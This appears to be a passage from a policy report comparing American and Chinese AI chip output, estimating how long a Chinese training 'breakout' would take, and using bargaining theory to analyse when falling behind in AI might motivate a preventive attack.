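| Ascend 960 | 16,000* | 1.0* | 288* | about twice the 950DT's* | first version early 2027* |
| Ascend 970 | 32,000* | 2.0* | 288* | 14.4* | 2028* |
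| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 | 288 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 8.8 | 288 | 22 | second half of 2026 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces, but it is somewhat faster with a model that runs on 8-bit numbers, because the 910C can't do arithmetic on those directly and has to use 16-bit ones. On-paper figures can also overstate an Ascend's performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, compared with 80 per cent in the table.

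Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio between its Rubin chip and Huawei's 950. On 17 September, Huawei announced that the first 960 would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, about nine months ahead of schedule. If it does, the ratio will be closer to 9 for most of the year. It is unclear how many 960s Huawei can make that early, because each needs twice as much memory as a 950.

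### How much China makes in a year

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that it would make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to data seen by Reuters and cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch estimates 800,000.

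The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's number for 2025 covers only the 910C, but Huawei also sold many of the older 910B, which is half of a 910C. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) reported that the same plan included up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models in 2026, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips. That total included dies Huawei already had in stock and relied on the company's own guesses about yield, according to IEEE ComSoc. Epoch estimates that Huawei got roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. An estimate of what SMIC could make in 2025 would leave those out, which may partly explain why Kessler's figure was so low.

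Kessler's figure now looks too low. In September 2026 Huawei claimed to have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has the standard 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips from the 910C alone. Some of them will have been made in 2026, and the number of super-nodes is Huawei's own claim, but the total fits Epoch's numbers much better than Kessler's.

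Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. It is well above the 2025 plan mainly because the 950PR doesn't need HBM. The table converts these counts to H100-equivalents, assuming for 2025 that two-thirds of the chips were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs, as in Epoch's account of how Huawei used its memory.

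| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | up to 200,000 | up to 160,000 |
| IDC, in The Decoder | 2025 | 812,000 | about 540,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | about 530,000 |
| Huawei's plan, in RCR Wireless | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | up to 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | about 120,000 |

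There is much less evidence for 2027. Epoch thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028, which implies a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents in 2027. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents if they were as fast as the 950PR, or 750,000 if they were as fast as the 960. The total might then be between 0.6 million and a little over 1 million. Huawei's output could therefore stay flat in 2027 even as CXMT makes several times as much HBM, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone.

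### The ratio to American designs

Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025. If most were Blackwells, with about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, they were equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s, or about 19 times Huawei's output in computing power. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 26 times Huawei's output. Huawei would fall further behind despite making nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, because Nvidia's average chip is becoming more powerful and Huawei's less powerful.

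Counting other companies on both sides hardly changes the ratio. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at about 80 per cent, which would make the Chinese total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom's help. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. A full year of TPUs probably raises the American total to 28 million or more, before counting Amazon's and AMD's chips. The ratio is then at least 25 to 1.

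DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market. This makes the gap look much smaller, but it counts weak and strong chips equally. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei's computing power is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in computing power. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch puts Huawei at 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, compared with about 0.5 and 1 per cent of its computing power. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a trained model can generate answers, so China's disadvantage might be somewhat smaller than 25 to 1 in a dash that mostly required running many copies of a model.

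### What Huawei's sales and clusters show

In October 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he believed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese market share, according to DIGITIMES. Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures are hard to collect. IDC's count for 2025 gave Nvidia 55 per cent of the market, with 2.2 million chips, and Huawei about 20 per cent. Nvidia's share then fell by 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a report that DIGITIMES cites. If that means Nvidia lost about a third of its previous share, it still had about 36 per cent, and Huawei would have needed to nearly double its share to pass it. Huawei could plausibly have done that in new sales. Nvidia's chips surely still make up most of the computing power in Chinese data centres, because they are more powerful and companies have been buying them for longer.

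Xu's other claim, that Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, is easier to believe, because he was admitting a production shortfall as well as boasting of strong demand. He also said the shortage would keep Huawei from threatening Nvidia abroad for some time, according to ServerNews. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

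Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei already does this with 384 chips, though with less than half the data rate per chip, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD will connect 8,192. At that size, Huawei can't keep every connection fast. The chips sit in racks of 64, which form groups of 1,024, and data that travels far has to share links. This arrangement suits some models, such as "mixture of experts" models, which use only a few of their many parts for each word, so a developer can spread the parts over thousands of chips that exchange very short messages.

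However, linking chips does not create more computing power. At peak speed, all 8,192 chips in the SuperPoD do as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, which would fill 17 Nvidia racks. The extra chips also use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an actual H100 and its share of the server. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate the extra consumption. The shortage of chips is harder to get around, and the site has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

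Training models is harder for Huawei's clusters than running them, and it matters more for a breakout. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories still largely trained on Nvidia chips and ran the finished models on domestic ones. This may be changing. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. DeepSeek is also reportedly helping Huawei design future chips. Better software could narrow the gap between the Ascends' theoretical and actual performance, but it wouldn't change the number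 of chips.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Chinese state media argue that the restrictions backfired. A Global Times commentary in November 2026 credits them with speeding up the development of a self-sufficient chip industry, and points to SMIC's profit, which rose 123 per cent in a year. Growing sales pay for research, which leads to better chips and more sales. Beijing was reluctant to let in the H20 and the H200 after Washington had allowed their sale, which gives this argument some support.

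The economics writer Sebastian Mallaby, who backed the controls in 2022, now has doubts too. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Mallaby (2026) says that he began to waver when DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite the controls, and he thinks Chinese models are only three to six months behind. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replies that Chinese laboratories themselves complain of too little computing power. He says that without the controls, China would have used state subsidies to build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

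Both men can be right. Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to compete for, but blocking lithography machines and HBM limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei already can't meet demand, so more customers don't raise its output this year, although their money can pay for factories that raise it later. So far the controls seem to have increased Huawei's share of the Chinese market more than the amount of computing power China makes.

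Huawei's change from the 910C to the 950 is the best evidence that the controls have held output down. With TSMC's dies and Korean memory, Huawei made a chip with 80 per cent of an H100's computing power. When it had to rely on SMIC and CXMT, it made one with 50 per cent and gave half of that year's chips slower memory. Foreign parts therefore contributed a good deal to the record output of 2025, so it can't be counted as a success for self-reliance. The controls also don't fully explain China's investment in chips, because Beijing had made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan seven years before the October 2022 rules.

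The case that the controls backfired is stronger for the 2030s. Huawei plans to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. US controls do not explicitly cover many of the tools for this. Huawei doesn't expect to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process. Chinese memory production should also be far larger by 2030. In an optimistic scenario that Epoch calls very rough, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

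## How long a Chinese breakout would take

American companies sell about 25 times as much AI computing power each year as China makes, but China would not necessarily need 25 times as long to build a given system. Breakout time consists of the time to gather enough chips and the time to run them. The running time is

running time = C ÷ (N × s × u)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations the job needs, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. That share is well below 100 per cent, because chips often have to wait for data.

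Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 125 times the rough guess for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve 35 per cent of their peak speed, 200,000 H100s would finish the run in about 830 days, and a million would finish it in about 165 days. The size of the run is arbitrary, so these times are useful only for comparing countries.

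A country can start before it has all its chips. The job takes about 453,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is the work one H100 does in a year at that 35 per cent. Suppose a country starts with 200,000 H100-equivalents and adds 880,000 a year, which is what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. After T years it has done 200,000 × T + 440,000 × T² chip-years of work, so it finishes in about 300 days, instead of the 830 it would need with only the first 200,000 chips. If it waited until it had a million chips before starting, it would need about 500 days, including the wait. Both the 300-day and 500-day figures are too low for China, because half of the Ascends Huawei is making in 2026 have slow memory and are poorly suited to training.

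### The two countries' chips

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. These figures give the United States about 14.4 million and China about 2 million. Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the Chinese number. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the rest of the estimate is right, China's total could be from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

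The table applies the formula to all the chips in each country and to one large site in each. The sites are SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Huawei's Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the United States | 14.4 million | 11 days |
| All AI chips in China | 2 million | 83 days |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.16 million | 143 days |
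| Horinger | 81,000 | 5.6 years |

China's disadvantage is therefore about 7 to 1 for the whole country and 14 to 1 for these two sites. No government could put all its chips on one run, because they are spread across hundreds of buildings, belong to competing companies and are needed for other work. Single sites are a better guide to what a country could do quickly. Horinger has about as much capacity as a Google site in Nebraska had in August 2024, when that site was the largest in Epoch AI's records. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and even at that size it would need more than three years for the job.

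The formula also assumes that Chinese chips achieve the same share of their peak speed as American ones. Epoch AI thinks they achieve less, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Using DeepSeek's lower figure for the 910C would lengthen Horinger's breakout time from 5.6 to about 7.5 years.

The final training run is also only part of the work. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs. In either country, a project that started without a finished training recipe would take at least twice as long as the table shows.

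### What could shorten the time

The next table starts from 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of China's stock, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Running time |
|---|---|
| None | 830 days |
| Chips achieve 26 per cent of peak speed, not 35 | 1,100 days |
| Twice as many chips, taken from serving users | 415 days |
| A million chips pooled from many sites | 165 days |
| The same million at half the efficiency | 330 days |
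| The job needs a quarter of the computing | 205 days |
| The job needs a sixth of the computing | 140 days |
| The job needs a tenth of the computing | 83 days |

**Better algorithms.** The last three rows cover the range of savings that Epoch AI reports. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. DeepSeek's R1 may have used about a tenth as much computing as o1, although the o1 figure is a guess. Savings can be larger on single tests.

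Such savings narrow the ratio between the countries only if China gets more of them. Epoch's Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to discover methods faster. Laboratories with many chips can test more ideas, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more computing the larger the model. Scarcity does push laboratories to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. But copying doesn't help China much more than it helps the United States, because American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers just as easily.

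**Chips that serve users.** OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and split them roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A laboratory with that split could halve its running time by turning its customers away. The United States also has a further reserve, because the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, by You's calculations, and a few American technology companies hold most of the rest. China would gain less from diverting chips this way, because many of those serving its users are domestic ones that are poor at training. But Beijing could probably order the change more easily than Washington could.

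**A national pool.** China has a state programme, "East Data, West Computing", to build and connect data centres across the country. The country had 633 large or very large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Training one model across distant sites is difficult because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and chips in a training run normally exchange data far more often than that. Developers can let each site work alone for a while and combine the results occasionally, but this reduces quality or speed. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a Chinese network linking 40 cities is claimed to achieve 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl, a data-centre contractor, is repeating the project's own figure, which is hard to believe for a leading training run. Even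 at half the efficiency of a single data centre, though, a million pooled chips would outperform 200,000 in one place. Pooling is probably the most useful thing a determined Chinese government could do, but it would disrupt much of the country's commercial AI while it lasted.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. American laboratories increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever worked. They now use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer who trains on the finished model's answers gets much of the benefit without the trial and error. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful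 model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation reduces the computing a laboratory needs several-fold. A fourfold reduction would cut the 830 days to about 205. But distillation works only up to roughly the level of the model being copied. It can help China match the best system the Americans sell, but it helps much less in reaching a system that nobody has built or that an American laboratory keeps to itself. It would therefore help least against a secret American dash, which is the most important case here.

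American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that this may not last, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding skill least, because the model edits and tests code on the customer's own machine, where the customer can record its work.

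**Stolen weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, skips the training run. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can move in about 22 hours. If it succeeded, theft would therefore do more for China than any other change to the formula. But it would not provide the chips to run many copies of the stolen model or to train its successor, and China would start to fall behind again as soon as the Americans improved their own model.

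### The measured lag

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from the chip counts. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind since January 2026.

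The four months may not mean that the gap has narrowed. The average difference was 8 points on the index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated gap depends on whether a Chinese model is compared with the next American model above it, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them. The pseudonymous scaling01 prefers the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

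Some measures make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says Stanford University's annual AI report found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top models. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* says Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record low of 6 per cent in July, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. But a percentage on a test doesn't translate into time, and differences shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) wrongly predicted that China would match American models that year. Epoch's index shows an American model in the lead throughout.

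The measured lag also excludes unreleased models. ChinaTalk estimates that these add about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. That would make the real lag about nine months.

### Why a large chip gap produces a short lag

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch's estimate. If a follower starts with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power and also quadruples it every year, it reaches the leader's present level in two years. A follower that starts with a sixty-fourth takes three years. The lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's and follower's computing power, whereas the running time of a fixed job grows in direct proportion to that ratio.

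Better methods shorten the lag further. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP concludes that this gap alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is consistent with computing power quadrupling each year while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year.

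IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, leaving a lag close to the one Epoch measures. By the same arithmetic, 6.5 months is equivalent to a factor of four in computing power, which agrees with Epoch's "several-fold". The evidence for both estimates is thin, and IFP had to rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own models, so their agreement is reassuring but not strong confirmation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

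These figures suggest that the observed lag is a poor estimate of the breakout gap, because it comes from a commercial race in which American companies sell access to nearly everything they make. In a dash they might stop selling, and China would lose the months it gains by following. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag in that case would be 13 to 14 months. Its author suspects that copying saves more time than IFP estimates, because followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply.

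The calculation assumes that Chinese computing power grows as fast as American computing power. If it only doubled each year while better methods spread as before, China would need about 18 months instead of 13 to reach the present US level, and the lag would keep growing. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents rose by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, so China would need imported, rented or smuggled chips to double its computing power each year.

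### When AI does the research

The logarithmic relationship between computing power and AI capabilities helps China as long as people do most of the research. Epoch AI notes that once AI systems do most of it, chips substitute for researchers, and the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed fixed.

In an example with invented numbers, the United States starts seven months ahead of China with 16 times the chips, and both countries then hand their research to AI. The United States can run 16 times as many AI researchers. Because they duplicate some of each other's work, suppose that research speeds up only with the square root of their number, which makes American research four times as fast as Chinese. After six months, the Americans have made 24 months of progress at the Chinese pace and China has made six, so the lead has grown from seven months to 25. If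 American research is only twice as fast, the lead grows to 13 months.

The result depends almost entirely on that speed advantage, which nobody has measured. Experiments take time however many researchers are waiting for them, and ideas may get harder to find, both of which would reduce the advantage. The example also leaves out that the country with the better model has better researchers as well as more of them, which would increase it. In April 2026, Ho thought AI was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in speeding up research, and expected that to change within a few years. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) cites newer assessments suggesting that the change could come sooner than people had thought.

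### Which way the gap is moving

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is probably widening in the near term. If 72 per cent of the chips from American designers stay in the United States, the 25 to 1 ratio in annual output means that the country is adding about 18 times as much computing power as China. The ratio for everything installed since 2022 is 7 to 1, and it will rise towards 18 to 1 unless China imports or smuggles a great many chips.

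The new limits on rented chips should have an effect sooner. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation would first affect the updates between major releases, and that limits on rented chips would then slow the large training runs behind the major releases.

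Forecasts for 2027 mostly point to a wider gap. The Global Times cited a late-November CNBC report that the two restrictions could widen the gap through 2027, and quoted the Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang as saying it "could persist for quite some time". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months, a modest increase from seven, as expected from the logarithm. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

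The longer-term trend is less clear. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI computing will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. It measures this share by electrical power, which overstates China's strength because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and won't predict beyond that.

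The date at which superintelligence becomes possible therefore matters as much as the size of the gap. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that strict controls make little sense if AI has reached a plateau. Epoch's index has kept rising at a steady rate, but the argument also applies if AI is approaching superintelligence slowly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects American chips to decide a race that ends in 2027 or 2028, but acknowledges that China would be in a strong position if the decisive speed-up came in the 2030s. By then China may have better lithography machines and far more memory, and its larger electricity supply would be a greater advantage.

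## When falling behind gives a reason to strike first

If the United States made an all-out push, China might trail by more than a year, compared with roughly seven months now. A lag alone is not a reason to attack, and most countries that fall behind accept it. Political scientists have a fairly exact account of when countries use force instead, which makes it possible to ask how much a gap in chips would have to matter before force made sense to either government.

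### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is some way of dividing whatever two countries are quarrelling over that both would prefer to fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out this puzzle and offers the commitment problem as one answer. A country that expects its rival to be much stronger next year may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. The rival could offer a generous treaty now, but next year it will be able to demand a new one, and no court can hold it to the old one. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that several other explanations of war also depend on a large and rapid shift in power.

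Washington could sincerely promise Beijing today that it would never use superintelligence to dictate terms to China, but a later president could break that promise, and by then China would be too weak to do anything about it.

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines the term as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the closest parallel to a war over export controls. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and that its leaders chose war because they expected decline and thought fighting was the lesser evil. After the American oil embargo that summer, Japan could estimate when its decline would come, because its navy was using up fuel it could not replace. A chip embargo creates less urgency because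 the chips China already has keep working and it can make more. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, which neither the United States nor Japan had in 1941.

### When a declining state attacks

In a simple model, two countries bargain in rounds over something worth 1 in total. The present round accounts for 1 − d of that value and all later rounds for d, so if d is 0.9, nine-tenths of the value lies in the future. If the declining country fights now, it wins everything with probability p. The war reduces its payoff by c1 and its rival's by c2, both as shares of the total value. From the next round on, the declining country's chance of winning is p − D.

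Fighting now is worth p − c1. The best peaceful offer is that the rival gives up the whole stake for the present round, worth 1 − d. After that, the rival could win a war with probability 1 − p + D at a cost of c2, so it will not settle for less than 1 − p + D − c2. That leaves the declining country at most p − D + c2. It attacks if

p − c1 > (1 − d) + d × (p − D + c2)

which is the same as

d × D > (1 − d)(1 − p) + c1 + d × c2

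A country that is falling behind has a reason to strike first when it would lose more by waiting than the sum of two amounts. The first is the most its rival can concede today beyond what the country could expect to win by force. The second is the cost of war to both sides, which they save by not fighting.

Suppose p is 0.4, D is 0.3, d is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1. The left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.25, so the country attacks. If war costs each side 0.2, the right side rises to 0.44 and there is peace. With these numbers, the cost of war matters more than any plausible change in D. The country cannot lose more than its current 0.4 chance of winning, and losing all of it would raise the left side only to 0.36, still below 0.44. A weak country therefore has little to gain by fighting, even when it fears a stronger rival.

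The speed of the shift also matters. If the same fall of 0.3 came in three rounds of 0.1 each, and each side lost 0.1 by going to war, the country could get as much as 0.42 by waiting, compared with 0.30 by fighting. Waiting would be better because the rival would have time to make concessions in each round. So a slow approach to superintelligence would be safer than a sudden one, even if it ended with the same American lead.

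In this model, starting a war is never worthwhile if the two sides' losses would equal the whole stake, and a nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy at least that much. An attack that does less damage is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in the model than open war. If an attack caused each side a loss of only 0.02, an expected fall of about 0.11 would be enough to give a reason to strike. But sabotage delays a rival's project without settling the dispute, so the attacker would also gain less than the model assumes.

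### What chip controls do to each side's fear

Either country could be the declining one. China loses power if the United States reaches superintelligence well ahead of it, and the United States loses power if China catches up. Chip controls increase China's loss and reduce that of the United States.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work. War costs each side 0.1, d is 0.9, and China would win a war with probability 0.4 and the United States with probability 0.6. At those values, China has a reason to attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.28, and the United States has one if it expects its chance to fall by more than about 0.26.

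| Policy | Fall Beijing expects | Fall Washington expects | Who has a reason to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.05 | 0.30 | Washington |
| Moderate controls | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| Tight controls | 0.35 | 0.05 | Beijing |

So tightening controls could make war less likely up to a point and more likely after it, and nobody knows where current policy falls relative to that point.

In every row both governments expect to lose ground, which can only happen if their forecasts differ. One side's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so if they shared a forecast, only one could be in decline. Forecasts can easily differ when each side keeps its best systems secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides might also go to war each expecting to win, because they judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently. A government might also enter a confrontation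 without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

The two losses would also come at different times. Chip controls have the most effect over the next few years, while China depends on SMIC and has little memory of its own. Washington fears being overtaken mostly in the 2030s, when China may have better factories and will probably have more electricity. A country that expects a loss in ten years has no reason to attack this year, because it can wait until the shift is close and see whether it is still coming. So if superintelligence is only a few years away, the controls probably increase Beijing's motive to attack more than they reduce Washington's. If it is much further off, Beijing has time to respond by building factories.

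### When neither side can see the shift coming

D is an expected fall, so it depends on both the size of the shift and the chance that it happens. Suppose an American breakthrough would reduce China's chance of winning from 0.4 to zero. If war cost each side 0.1, Beijing would have a reason to attack only if it put the probability of that breakthrough above about 70 per cent. If war cost each side 0.2, Beijing would have no reason to attack even if the breakthrough were certain.

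In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined what happens when a state can hide its attempt to grow stronger. If everyone can see the attempt, the threat of attack deters it and there is peace. If the state can hide the attempt, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without good evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming at all.

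AI fits the second case better, because outsiders can hardly tell a dash from ordinary commercial work. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, if sabotage were easy, Beijing would be more likely to attack an American laboratory that was doing nothing unusual.

In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress might be safer. She thinks the danger lies in a long ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, and that a quicker and more transparent race would shorten it. But speed also gives the declining side less time to collect concessions. Whether speed helps depends on which is the greater danger, misjudgment or a sudden shift in power, and we can draw a clear conclusion from the bargaining model only about sudden shifts. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that a fast race also leads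 companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Transparency would help whichever danger is greater, but Kreps's proposal needs both speed and transparency, and racing governments have strong reasons to keep secrets.

### How likely a preventive attack is

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They leave aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what governments would do if progress towards it continued quickly.

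Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- how far the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable

The first three correspond roughly to D, p and the costs of war in the bargaining model. The fourth is not in the model, which assumes that a peaceful deal is possible. Suppose a country is sure it will have to fight next round. It holds half of the stake today, war costs it 0.2, and p and d are as before. A fall of only about 0.03 in its chance of winning would then be enough reason to fight now. If a deal were possible, no fall, however large, would be enough. A belief that war is coming could therefore do far more damage than a shortage of chips, and controls might contribute to that belief if Beijing took them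 as proof of American hostility.

Burdette and Demelash then work through three scenarios in which pressure to act might lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reaches the same conclusion. They write that war is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

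The bargaining model gives one reason why a monopolist might be more dangerous. Suppose a country with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 and expects its rival's own AGI to reduce that to 0.5. It would have a reason to attack as long as war cost each side less than about 18 per cent of the stake, compared with about 11 per cent for the declining country in the first example. The monopolist also knows that the technology works, whereas a country trying to prevent a monopoly would risk war over something that does not yet exist.

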